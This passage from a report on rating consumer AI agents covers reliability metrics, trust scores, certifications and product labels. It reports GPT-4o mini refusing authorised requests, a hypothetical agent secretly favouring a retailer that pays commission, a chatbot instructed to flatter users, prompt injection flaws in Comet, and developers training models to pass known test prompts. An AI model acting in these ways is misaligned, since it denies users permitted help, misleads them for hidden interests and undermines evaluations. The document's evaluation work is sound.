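The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises, because a more accurate agent has less room to be inconsistent. At 99% accuracy, outcome consistency can't fall below 0.96. But an erratic agent with 99% accuracy would still have only a 37% chance of completing 100 errands without a failure. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the worst failure could do, and on whether the user sees the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues similarly say that an agent that fails unpredictably 10% of the time may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but shouldn't act alone.

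Support from outside Princeton is mostly for the method. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, start from traditional engineering and also conclude that average accuracy measures capability, not reliability. They argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and evidence for the exact configuration in use. An update can therefore make test results out of date, along with a user's own record. They cite the Princeton work and don't compare models themselves, so they can't confirm that reliability has lagged behind accuracy.

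*ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents on scheduling, travel and customer support tasks. It builds on pass^*k* and combines repetition, rewording and faults, whereas the Princeton tests change one condition at a time. A combined test is closer to real use, where a user may phrase a request badly while a website is slow. But the models tested include Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are too old to show whether recent gains in capability have made agents more reliable.

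The Princeton results support part of the objection. Newer models broke fewer rules and were better calibrated, and GPT-5.5 succeeded every time at many more τ-bench tasks. More capable models have helped users considerably, but they haven't given users a reliable warning about which errands will go wrong.

### The questions a consumer would ask

Each of the twelve metrics corresponds to something a person with an inbox might reasonably want to know.

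| Metric | The consumer's question | What GAIA and τ-bench offer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | If I repeat this errand, will I get the same result? | Some evidence, from much shorter tasks |
| Types of action | Will it use the same tools each time? | Some evidence |
| Order of actions | Will it always check with me before it cancels, and not afterwards? | Some evidence, but not for this step specifically |
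| Use of resources | Could one errand use up my monthly allowance? | Little, because this depends on the product |
| Faults | What happens if a website stops responding halfway through? | Evidence for brief faults only |
| Data formats | Will it still find my receipts after a company redesigns them? | Evidence for small changes, such as dates |
| Rewording | Do I have to phrase the request in a particular way? | Good evidence for the models tested |
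| Calibration | When it says it is 90% sure, is it right nine times in ten? | Evidence for questions and airline bookings |
| Discrimination | Does it sound less sure about the errands it gets wrong? | The same |
| Brier score | Is its confidence worth reading at all? | The same |
| Compliance | Does it keep to my rules? | Evidence about an airline's written rules |
| Harm | When it breaks a rule, how bad is the result? | Little, because nothing in the tests is irreplaceable |

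τ-bench comes closest to the subscription errand, since its agents cancel things and handle money. But they work for the company, under a written policy, with a customer on hand to answer questions. A personal agent works for someone who may never have stated their rules and may be asleep. The test also has a correct final state for each booking, while no answer key exists for which subscriptions a person "no longer uses". Before anyone could measure reliability at that errand, they would have to decide what counts as a failure. Cancelling the right plan but telling the company the user's date of birth might count for one person and not for another.

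The tests also had short time limits, five minutes for a τ-bench task and ten for a GAIA task, which is probably too little time to show whether an agent loses instructions when its context is compacted. The tasks don't include memory that an agent has built up over months, or material with other people's secrets scattered through it.

Users can run a small consistency test themselves, as long as the task doesn't change anything in their accounts. For example, someone who has given an agent read-only access could ask it for a list of their subscriptions five times, rewording the request, starting a new conversation and clearing the agent's memory each time so that it can't repeat an earlier list. If the lists name different companies, at least one is wrong, and the user shouldn't rely on a single attempt. If all five match, the agent is consistent but may have missed the same subscription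 every time, so the user should still compare the list with a card statement.

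## Trust scores and grades, and who produces them

Rabanser and colleagues publish twelve numbers for each agent, more than most buyers will read. A trust score reduces the evidence to one number or letter, so someone has to decide what to measure and how much weight to give each measurement. Most existing scoring schemes are for businesses.

### RiskRubric's letter grades

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that promotes security in cloud computing and AI, launched RiskRubric in 2025 to grade AI models from A to F. According to *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025), each grade is based on more than 1,000 prompts that test reliability, more than 200 designed to make the model misbehave, and a review of the model's documentation. The first version covered over 40 models.

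Each model gets a grade in each of six categories, called pillars, and fixed weights combine these grades into a score from 0 to 100 and an overall letter. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) gives the weights for the first version and for a second that CSA has announced.

| Pillar | What the testers look at | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Data sources, training disclosures, licence terms | 15% | 16% |
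| Reliability | How much the answers vary | 20% | 16% |
| Security | Prompt injection and other attacks | 25% | 20% |
| Privacy | Requests for personal data, leaks of training data | 20% | 16% |
| Safety | Filters against harmful content | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | The model's history | 5% | Dropped |
| Excessive Agency | Whether the service stays within its scope | None | 16% |

The first version grades only models, so it does not cover the scaffold of a product such as Muse. Its privacy tests also miss much of what matters in an inbox. They can test whether a model repeats personal details from its training data, but not whether an agent would tell a streaming service about a mother's lost job.

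The second version is meant to cover finished agents, which would be tested on whole tasks, and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard. Several firms would do the testing, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard AI and Tumeryk. Each must keep its raw results for audit, declare which version of the method it used, and disclose when it is scoring its own product or an affiliate's. CSA planned to launch this version in the third quarter of 2026, but there appears to be no announcement of a launch as of early December. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026) mentions only models and MCP servers, so agent ratings may come later.

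Two of the testing firms also helped write the rules. Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the concept paper, according to SecurityBrief, and PointGuard AI says it contributed indicators for MCP servers. Both firms presumably know the subject well, but they benefit from rules that suit their own tools. CSA will publish a confidence index based on how many firms contributed to a score. Firms that use the same indicators can miss the same problems, so counting firms can overstate the evidence for a score.

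### A score built from reputation

HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* describes a draft standard from Hashgraph Online (HOL) that takes a different approach. It has no tests of its own for whole agents. Instead, it collects signals such as uptime, marketplace feedback and benchmark results, converts each one to a scale of 0 to 100, and takes a weighted average:

score = Σ (weight × component) ÷ Σ weights.

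HOL gives an example of an agent with 99.7 for uptime, 73.1 for its reputation on a feedback service called Ethos, 92.3 for the quality of its checked outputs and 85 for how many of them someone checked. It also has 86 on an arithmetic test, which counts half. The score is

(99.7 + 73.1 + 92.3 + 85 + 0.5 × 86) ÷ 4.5 = 87.4.

Anyone can repeat this sum, which isn't possible with most trust scores, but doing so only confirms the arithmetic. HOL lists 17 inputs and doesn't describe any of them as a test of privacy or of whether an agent stays within its permissions. Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, has by far the largest weight, at 6, while a model's size has a weight of 2.

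The score counts only the inputs that apply to an agent, so a consumer agent might not have an Arena result. If the agent in the example had an Arena result of 90, its score would be 88.9, and the Arena would account for 57% of the total weight. If its output quality then fell from 92.3 to 50, the score would drop by only four points.

An agent can score higher when evidence about it is missing. HOL explains that if an agent has no Ethos history, the formula uses the remaining inputs. Without its 73.1 from Ethos, the agent in the example would score 91.4 instead of 87.4. A company whose agent had mediocre reviews might therefore get a higher score by registering it again under another name. HOL marks missing inputs in the full record and suggests that scores based on little evidence could count for less, but neither helps a reader who sees only the total.

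HCS-25 is still a draft, and HOL says it is still assembling the catalogues of signals and inputs.

### A vendor's "credit score"

*The Credit Score for AI* (Arora, 2026) introduces AURA, a framework from the company SAFE that gives business agents an "AI Trust Score" from 0 to 100 and a green, amber or red light. AURA uses seven factors: accuracy and consistency, explainability, safety and security, reliability and resilience, speed, how often people have to step in, and business impact. Arora says the score isn't a black box but doesn't give the weights, and describes the calculation only as "some complicated math under the hood".

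A company running hundreds of agents may reasonably care about speed and business impact, but neither makes anyone's email safer. If the seven factors counted equally, a 35-point drop in an agent's safety and security score would lower its overall score by only five points, and a higher speed score could offset that drop.

A low count of human interventions is also ambiguous, because it might mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes or that people have stopped checking. Some practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they approve requests by default. An agent with such users would have few recorded interventions even if it made many mistakes.

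### Whether a better score means less harm

| Scheme | What it rates | Public evidence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskRubric, first version | Models | Method and report cards | Grades are free; CSA promised full test data to business users |
| RiskRubric, second version | Models and MCP servers, with agents planned | Concept paper and weights | CSA's announcement doesn't say |
| HCS-25 | Agents, models and tools | Inputs and default weights | HOL mentions no fee |
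| AURA | Business agents | Names of the factors | Presumably SAFE's customers |

None of the organisations in the table cites a study showing that agents or models with better scores cause less harm. The comparison with credit scores fails here because lenders can check a credit score against who later repaid. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' defences against hackers, does claim a link between its scores and the risk of a breach. Its *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology* says that the company weights each type of problem by the relative risk of a breach.

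A similar study of agents would record their scores on one date and count the serious failures that followed. It would have to be large. Suppose agents graded A cause severe harm in 1 of 10,000 errands and agents graded C in 3 of 10,000. With 5,000 errands in each group, there would most likely be no more than a couple of failures. With 100,000 in each, there would be about 10 failures against 30, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. Someone would also have to notice and report the failures, which users often don't do.

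### Two agents that both score 0.99

Even a score based on accurate measurements can hide what a user most needs to know. The Princeton safety formula multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity. Suppose agent A breaks a rule in 1% of its tasks, with a severity of 1.0, and agent B does so in 4%, with a severity of 0.25:

A: 1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99

B: 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99

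Suppose A's violation is cancelling a storage plan and losing ten years of photos, while B's is filling in an optional form field. Over 100 errands, A has a 63% chance of causing at least one severe loss. B will almost certainly break a minor rule but won't destroy anything.

The scores are equal because the scale counts one severe violation the same as four minor ones. A user may weigh them very differently. If the user values the lost photos at $5,000 and the annoyance of the form at $5, they lose an average of $50 per errand with A and 20 cents with B.

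In a small test, A can look like the better agent. In 78 independent runs, as many as in the τ-bench results, A has a 46% chance of breaking no rules and getting a perfect 1.00, while B has only a 4% chance. In about 44% of such tests, A would therefore get a perfect score and B wouldn't.

A grading scheme could instead average only the worst cases. In the worst 1% of tasks, the average severity is 1.0 for agent A and 0.25 for agent B. The scheme could also report severe violations separately, or withhold the top grade from any agent that has committed one. These methods still need far more than 78 runs. By the rule of three, even 300 runs without a severe violation would only show that the rate of such violations is probably below 1%.

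A score that combines several qualities can hide a failure in one of them. Under the basic weights in RiskRubric's second version, a product with full marks on five pillars and zero for privacy would score 84. Its report card should show the zero, but a shop or an advert might show only the letter grade.

### Weights, reviews, judges and updates

The weights themselves are a matter of judgement, and changing them can reverse a ranking. Imagine a product that scores 90 for reliability, security and privacy, 60 for transparency and safety, and 70 for the remaining pillar, whether that is Reputation or Excessive Agency. A rival scores 78 on everything. Under RiskRubric's first set of weights, the uneven product wins by 80 to 78. Under the second set it loses by 77 to 78, though neither product has changed. (CSA also plans to adjust the weights to the type of service, so real results could differ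 from this.)

CSA has good reasons for some of the changes. Catteddu says the Reputation pillar conflated a vendor's record with its model's behavior, and staying within scope clearly matters for an agent. But if an agent scores one or two points higher than a rival, the choice of weights may be the only reason.

Once a score helps sell a product, developers will train their models to score well. A developer who knows the 200 attack prompts in a test can teach the model to resist those prompts and little else. Keeping the prompts secret helps, but then outsiders can't check the test.

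Scores based on user feedback have another problem, because people can fake it. Say an agent has 50 honest reviews that average three stars. To raise the average to 4.5, its maker would need

(50 × 3 + 5*n*) ÷ (50 + *n*) = 4.5, so *n* = 150

invented five-star reviews, which isn't many for a determined company. HOL warns that sources of data differ in how easily people can manipulate them, and recommends keeping such sources apart, each with its own weight. Honest reviews have limits too. Most participants in HAT-Lab noticed nothing when an attacker had taken over their agent, so many of them might have given it five stars.

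Many tests use a model as the judge, and its errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its runs, the judge would flag about 2.9% of its runs, and more than two-thirds of those flags would be false alarms. An agent that breaks the rule four times as often, in 4% of its runs, would be flagged in about 5.5%, which is less than twice the first agent's rate.

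A score can also stay in use after the agent or model it rated has changed. HCS-25 records include a date and the version of the scoring method, but HOL's example doesn't identify the agent's version. For RiskRubric, Sima promised monthly updates, while Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) says that models get a new score every day. Daily scoring would solve most of the problem for models, though a grade copied onto a sales page could still be out of date.

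### Loyal Agents

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, is working with Stanford University on a project about "loyal" AI agents. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* defines these as agents that put the consumer's interests first and are open and secure in how they work, including when a task involves the person's identity, their money or a lot to lose. The definition borrows from the law on fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must put someone else's interests first.

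Loyalty is different from competence, which the project treats as part of a separate duty of care. An agent that overlooks a cheaper dishwasher is careless, while one that finds it but recommends another because the manufacturer pays its company a commission is disloyal. Both give the user the same bad advice, but only the disloyal agent would give worse advice as it became better at hiding the reason.

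*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) turns this definition of loyalty into specific duties that a tester can check. The user and the agent's company sign a contract that sets out these duties, and a separate file lists what the user has authorised, such as a spending limit and approved shops. One duty, for example, is to disclose any vendor payment that influences a recommendation.

The agent then works through 47 written scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. Seven scorers written in ordinary code check clear-cut matters, such as whether the agent offered a chance to confirm. A model then judges whether the whole response met the duties in the contract.

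Greenwood ran the test on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions that spelled out its duties. The model passed the final judgement in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. A notable cause of failure was excessive caution. The model declined requests that the user had authorised, which a test only for overstepping would have missed.

The test provides much less evidence about disloyalty. Only two of the 40 consumer scenarios contained a conflict of interest that the scorer could check, and the model passed both. By the exact formula used for a user's own record, two passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. Greenwood says that GPT-4o mini was a stand-in for a real product, and that he hasn't yet measured how much the judge's verdicts vary.

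The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes plans for an open, neutral service that rates agents' performance and the legal duties they accept. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published ratings of named products.

Nobody has settled who would award trust scores or grades. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a discussion in which participants considered Consumer Reports itself, a new professional association, and a movement like the one behind B Corp certificates for companies. Some participants wanted three levels of loyalty, while others wanted a simple yes or no.

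Consumer Reports is more independent than a vendor, but it is also developing personal agents of its own, as its *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* explains, and would have to keep that work separate from any ratings. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Visa took part in one of the project's workshops. Consumer Reports may need their help to get access to products, but these companies would also like standards they can easily meet.

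For now, users can't assume that an agent's company owes them loyalty. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none expressly accepted a duty of loyalty. Paying for a better plan generally made no difference. He argues that a company building an agent on another firm's model could accept specific duties in its own terms, as some suppliers of software to law firms already do.

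### When a shop pays the agent's company

The dishwasher is an invented example from Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, which doesn't document a real agent doing this. But a company that offers a free agent has to earn money somehow, and a commission from a retailer is an obvious way. In the subscription errand, an agent whose company had a deal with a streaming service might rate that service's plan as "worth keeping" slightly too often.

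A user would rarely detect this. The favoured product may be good, and the agent can give true reasons for choosing it while leaving out a better product. The bias might instead come from the search tool the model uses, where the company could rank partner shops higher. In that case the model could compare ten dishwashers fairly, but the best one might not be among them.

A tester could find the bias by giving the agent the same request many times, with the commission attached to one shop in half the runs and to a rival in the other half. An unbiased agent should recommend each shop as often in one half as in the other. If the commission raised a shop's share of recommendations from 50% to 60%, the tester would need about 400 runs in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which is far more than a user's own purchases would provide.

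This also shows why an outsider needs the company's cooperation. A tester who doesn't know which shops pay doesn't know what to vary, so they can see that an agent prefers one shop but can't tell why.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic record of what developers publish about their agents. Researchers at several universities compiled it from public information about 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, eight of them about safety, evaluation and social impact.

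They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in those eight fields. Business products had the most gaps. For the 17 chat and browser agents, which are closer to what consumers use, 66 of 136 entries were empty.

Staufer and colleagues found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. Only three had documented testing by a third party. Four had a system card about the agent itself and not only its model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. More agents had published results on capability benchmarks (nine of the 30) than on safety tests.

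Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in only one. Perplexity's Comet is a browser that carries out tasks with little chance for the user to intervene. No safety evaluation of the agent was found, though security researchers had reported several prompt injection flaws in it during 2025.

These figures measure disclosure, not safety. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and a company may run careful tests without publishing them. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. An empty field means that a consumer can't check the agent's safety, not that the agent is dangerous. Under the odds formula, it should count against an agent only to the extent that careless companies are more likely than careful ones to leave the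 information unpublished.

The 2025 edition of the Index, still the latest as of June 2026, also predates Muse and Dots. OpenAI has since published tests of Dots against prompt injection, and Meta has described how it isolates Muse, so the newest consumer agents have more documentation than many of the 30 agents in the Index.

Part of the gap comes from how companies build agents. Most products in the Index combine a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google with another firm's scaffold. The model's developer can't test every such product, and the firm that builds it may know little about how the model was tested. Each can cite the other's work, and nobody has examined the combination that the customer uses.

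### What an independent tester needs

Outsiders can learn a fair amount with ordinary accounts, as Michael and Roesner did when they tested permission settings. But they couldn't see the company's server logs, and they had no way to know whether the agent would still behave the same a month later. Fuller testing would take five things:

- Test accounts with realistic mail, payment cards and shopping sites, which the tester can restore after each run
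- Logs of everything the agent read, sent and changed, written by software that the agent can't alter
- A notice whenever the company changes the model or scaffold, so that the tester knows when to start again
- Permission to attack the agent without losing the account or facing a lawsuit
- A list of the businesses that pay the agent's company

The websites an agent visits can also object. According to Staufer and colleagues, Amazon threatened legal action over Comet because the agent didn't identify itself as one. A tester who sent an agent to a real shop's website 800 times might face a similar threat, so they would need the shop's consent or a working copy of the site.

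The best-known certificate for agents, AIUC-1, covers some of this. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 requirements for areas such as security, reliability and privacy. A company seeking certification first works with AIUC to fix any gaps. According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC then tests the working system with attacks such as prompt injection, and an accredited auditor reviews the evidence. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and the full review every year.

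This gives the testers much better access than outsiders have, and it applies to an agent rather than just a model. But in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out weaknesses in the standard. It doesn't define "AI agent", so the company being certified decides which agent, tools and data are in scope. A company could have its agent certified with read-only access to email, then sell it with access to a browser and a password store as well. The company also chooses and pays its auditor.

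AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated. Schellman responds to part of this concern by saying it only assesses clients and doesn't advise them, but AIUC both helps clients prepare and tests them.

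AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused losses. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often insist on certain steps before certification. The argument is reasonable for losses that lead to a claim, but much weaker for a privacy leak nobody notices or a consumer who loses $40 and never complains, since neither costs the insurer anything.

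The certificate is also intended for business customers, who can ask a supplier which version the auditors examined and what the last quarterly test found. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which contributed to the standard, now lets companies display AIUC-1's trustmark in its public registry. A consumer who found the trustmark there would learn that an agent had passed, but would have to ask the company exactly what the certification covered. AIUC-1 doesn't appear to require companies to tell customers when an agent changes between tests. Schellman's incomplete list of tested risks doesn't mention favouring a retailer.

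Laws on advanced AI have so far not been designed to help outsiders test consumer products. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. They must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but the act doesn't require them to give testers accounts, logs or permission to study a consumer product. To count as a catastrophe under the act, a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so an agent wrongly cancelling millions of subscriptions would probably not qualify.

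## Whether consumers understand and use labels

Most buyers would see a trust score only on a label, a short standard display of facts or ratings about a product. To help the user who had unwanted subscriptions, a label has to be accurate, and the user has to notice it, understand it and act differently because of it.

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose the labels are accurate for 80% of agents, half of users notice them, 60% of those understand them and 30% of those act on them. The share of users who act on an accurate label is then

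0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 7%.

In an invented example, just under 2% of consumers act on a false label. A label that nobody notices wastes money. If a label is false, designing it so that more people notice, understand and act on it does harm, because it leads more of them to the wrong agent.

### Accuracy when companies describe themselves

Apple has required privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020, and Google added a similar "Data safety" section to its store in 2022. In both stores, the app's developer fills in the label.

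Simon Koch and colleagues checked the accuracy of Apple's privacy labels in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022). They opened 1,687 iPhone apps, did nothing else in them, and recorded what the apps sent over the internet. At least 276 (16%) sent data that their labels didn't declare. The true share is probably higher, because this method misses anything an app sends only after the user logs in or taps a button. In January 2021, Geoffrey Fowler spot-checked about two dozen apps for the Washington Post and found that more than a dozen had misleading or wrong labels.

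The Mozilla Foundation's *See No Evil* (2023) compared the Google Play labels of 40 popular apps with their privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. This is weaker evidence than recorded traffic. Google objected that a company's privacy policy often covers many products, so it can mention data that a given app never collects. But a buyer who sees a label and a policy that conflict still can't tell which is true.

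Self-declared labels for agents would be harder to check than those for apps. Koch and colleagues could intercept an app's data as it left a phone they had in hand. But the emails that Muse reads never pass through the user's phone on their way to Meta, so outsiders can't record their route.

### Labels for connected devices

Governments have tried to make labels on connected devices such as routers and cameras more accurate by having someone other than the manufacturer approve each label.

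Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, launched in 2020, has four levels. According to Cybersecurity Magazine, Level 1 requires that a device have no universal default password and that its developer commit to security updates and publish a policy for reporting flaws. Approved independent laboratories test devices for the upper levels. By mid-February 2026, 870 products had a label, according to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers*, a factsheet from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). Shoppers can check a label against the Cyber Security Agency's public *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme (CLS) Product List*, and the agency asks them to report any product that displays the label but isn't listed.

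The 870 products show that manufacturers find the label worth having, but they don't show whether buyers read it. For home routers, Singapore doesn't rely on buyers to check the label. Young (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reports that every home router on sale must already meet Level 1 and that the government intends to raise the minimum to Level 2 by 2027. The government is also considering the same rule for internet-connected cameras. A minimum level protects people who have never heard of the scheme, so the label has to be accurate but doesn't have to pass the other three steps.

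The United States has moved more slowly. The Biden administration announced the Cyber Trust Mark in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set out the rules in *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024). The label has a mark and a QR code that links to a public registry with details about the product. The first lead administrator, the testing company UL, withdrew in December 2025, and the FCC named a replacement the following April in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). The FCC expects the companies that award the labels to share the administrator's costs.

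As of early December 2026, no product appears to carry the Cyber Trust Mark. The FCC commissioner in charge wants labels on products in 2027, according to Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026), but the agency still has to settle the security requirements and tests. It has proposed that manufacturers renew their certification every three years and that label administrators test samples of products already on sale. Baby monitors, security cameras and products marketed to children may face more frequent checks, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The public can comment until 23 December.

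Muse couldn't get the American mark even if the programme were running. Under the definition quoted in Legal 500, an eligible device must emit radio signals and have a sensor or a moving part for interacting with the physical world. The rules also cover the app and servers that a device needs, so a smart speaker and its maker's own cloud service could qualify. If the speaker connects to another company's agent, that agent probably couldn't qualify, because the rules exclude outside components that the manufacturer doesn't control.

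The three-year renewal period wouldn't suit agents either. A company that changed its agent every two weeks would release about 78 versions in that time, and the laboratory would have tested only the first.

### Whether people notice a label

For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users, mostly of ChatGPT and Gemini, about how they choose an AI tool. They recruited the users between August and October 2025 without mentioning security or privacy. Popularity was the main factor for 14 of them. Twelve mentioned how well the tool fitted their needs, and seven the price. Seven brought up security or privacy unprompted, and ten said the information they needed about it wasn't readily available or usable when they were choosing a tool.

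Ten of the 14 people who relied on popularity also took it as a sign that a tool was secure. One reasoned that if he had a problem with a tool as big as ChatGPT, everybody else would have it too. This makes some sense, since security researchers look harder at popular products and journalists report their failures. But popular agents are also more attractive to attackers, so Muse's ten million downloads are weak evidence that it is safer than a smaller rival.

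Fifteen of the 21 people had consulted a company's official documents, and nearly all of those had skimmed them. One felt better after looking at a privacy policy, even though she didn't really understand it and soon got bored. A label could reassure people who glance at it in the same way, whatever facts it contained.

The timing of a label affects whether people use it. Android phones used to list an app's permissions only after the user had picked the app. In *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process* (2013), Patrick Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and Norman Sadeh put a short "Privacy Facts" display on the page where people compare apps, and tested it with 20 people in a laboratory and 366 online. The display helped participants choose apps that requested fewer permissions.

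Users give an agent access in stages rather than at a single moment. Muse has little access when first installed. It gets more when the user connects an inbox, logs in to a shop or stores a password, perhaps weeks later. By then the user has left the app store, so a label there can't help much. Google's permission page appears at a better time, but Google designs that page, and it describes what the agent can access, not the agent's track record.

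### Whether people understand it

A standard layout makes information in privacy policies easier to find. *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (Kelley, Cranor and colleagues, 2010), an online study with 764 participants, compared policies written as ordinary text with policies in standard formats modelled on food nutrition labels. People who used the standard formats found information faster and more accurately, and enjoyed reading the policies more.

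Apple's version was less successful. Shikun Zhang and colleagues (2022), including Cranor, interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* and found that the labels' structure confused them and some of the terms were unfamiliar. The labels also weren't connected to the phone's permission settings, so users who disliked what they read couldn't act on it from the label, except by not installing the app.

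*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison for AI. It summarised two imaginary supermarket systems, each on a one-page card and in a longer report. One system was a checkout that recognises faces, and the other was a car park camera that reads number plates. Each participant used the card for one system and the report for the other, and wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Of the 235 participants, 105 were members of the public who roughly matched the American population by age, sex and race.

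| Members of the public | With the report | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the email, out of 5 | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| Arguments in the email | 1.57 | 2.34 |
| Average time | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability, out of 100 | 49 | 63 |
| Preferred it | 30% | 70% |

The card clearly worked better than the report. Two of the researchers rated the emails themselves, but they didn't know which document each writer had used. But even with the card, the public's emails averaged under 3 out of 5, and some participants across the study found the card too simple for a complex decision. The ratings measured how well people argued from the information, not whether they reached the right conclusion, so an email in favour of the face-recognising checkout could score as well as one against it.

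People can also read a label correctly but draw the wrong conclusion because they already hold mistaken beliefs about AI. Cao and colleagues cite research by Malki and others in which users often wrongly assumed that deleting their data, or opting out of training, removes what a model has already learned. The label "You can delete your data" would be accurate but would encourage that mistake.

### Whether it changes what people do

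Experiments on connected devices are fairly encouraging. In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception and Willingness to Purchase IoT Devices?* (2021), Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues showed 1,371 people possible statements from a security and privacy label. Participants saw more risk in a device whose maker sold their data, and were more willing to buy one whose maker didn't keep or share it. But their sense of risk didn't always match their willingness to buy, sometimes because they expected the safer option to be inconvenient.

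People can say they would buy a safer device without spending any money, so Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) ran a second study, *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, which gave 180 participants a financial reason to answer honestly. Participants would pay significantly more for better security and privacy practices. They would pay the largest premium for storing their data in the cloud without identifying them, and the smallest for replacing a plain password with a two-step login.

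That order of preference is unfortunate for agents. Users can confirm that a login asks for a second step, which would protect a Muse account from someone who has stolen the Facebook password, but they have to take the company's word for how it stores their data. A label could therefore change what people buy and still steer them towards promises that nobody has checked.

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302. A label showing that auditors had approved an AI system increased people's trust in it and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about data, but were less convinced that it could show whether the system worked well.

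Higher trust is good only if the system deserves it. The survey didn't test whether people could tell a careful audit from a superficial one, so a badly run certification scheme might have raised trust just as much. A label would be most persuasive for high-stakes systems, such as an agent with access to an inbox and stored passwords, and misplaced trust in these systems would also do users the most harm.

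Warnings, by contrast, are meant to lower trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real dispute from their own life with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Three groups saw a banner above the conversation throughout, and a fourth saw none. The first group's banner said only that the chatbot was AI. The second group's added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

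The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measure. The two stronger warnings lowered trust, perceived objectivity and the wish to use the chatbot again. None of the banners reliably made participants less sure they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

Even the changes in opinion were small. The largest was a fall in moral trust of 0.18 standard deviations. If answers followed a bell curve, there would be about a 55% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw that warning trusted the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person who saw no banner. If the warning had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

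The contrast in the title is also less certain than it sounds. With the strongest warning, perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 standard deviations, and participants' belief that they were in the right fell by 0.09. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and their results are compatible with a drop of up to 0.20 in participants' belief that they were in the right. The warnings seem to have had at most a small influence on what people concluded about themselves, and possibly none.

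This result applies only partly to agents. People have strong reasons to believe they behaved well in a quarrel, and no document can settle the matter. Someone checking a cancellation has less pride at stake and can look at the contract. The result is more relevant when the user has made a false assumption, such as that a gym membership is month to month, and the agent goes along with it. A permanent banner about agreeable AI probably wouldn't prompt the user to check the contract, because it doesn't mention the gym or the fee. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that general warnings may fail because people don't feel the risk applies to them.

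### A grade, a set of facts or a warning

A single grade is the easiest label to notice and compare, and it only has to be a better guide than popularity, which many people use now. One participant in Cao and colleagues' study wanted an independent website showing which tool is safest and which company sells data. Regulators can also require a minimum grade, as in Singapore, and companies may improve a product to avoid a C even if few customers check the grade.

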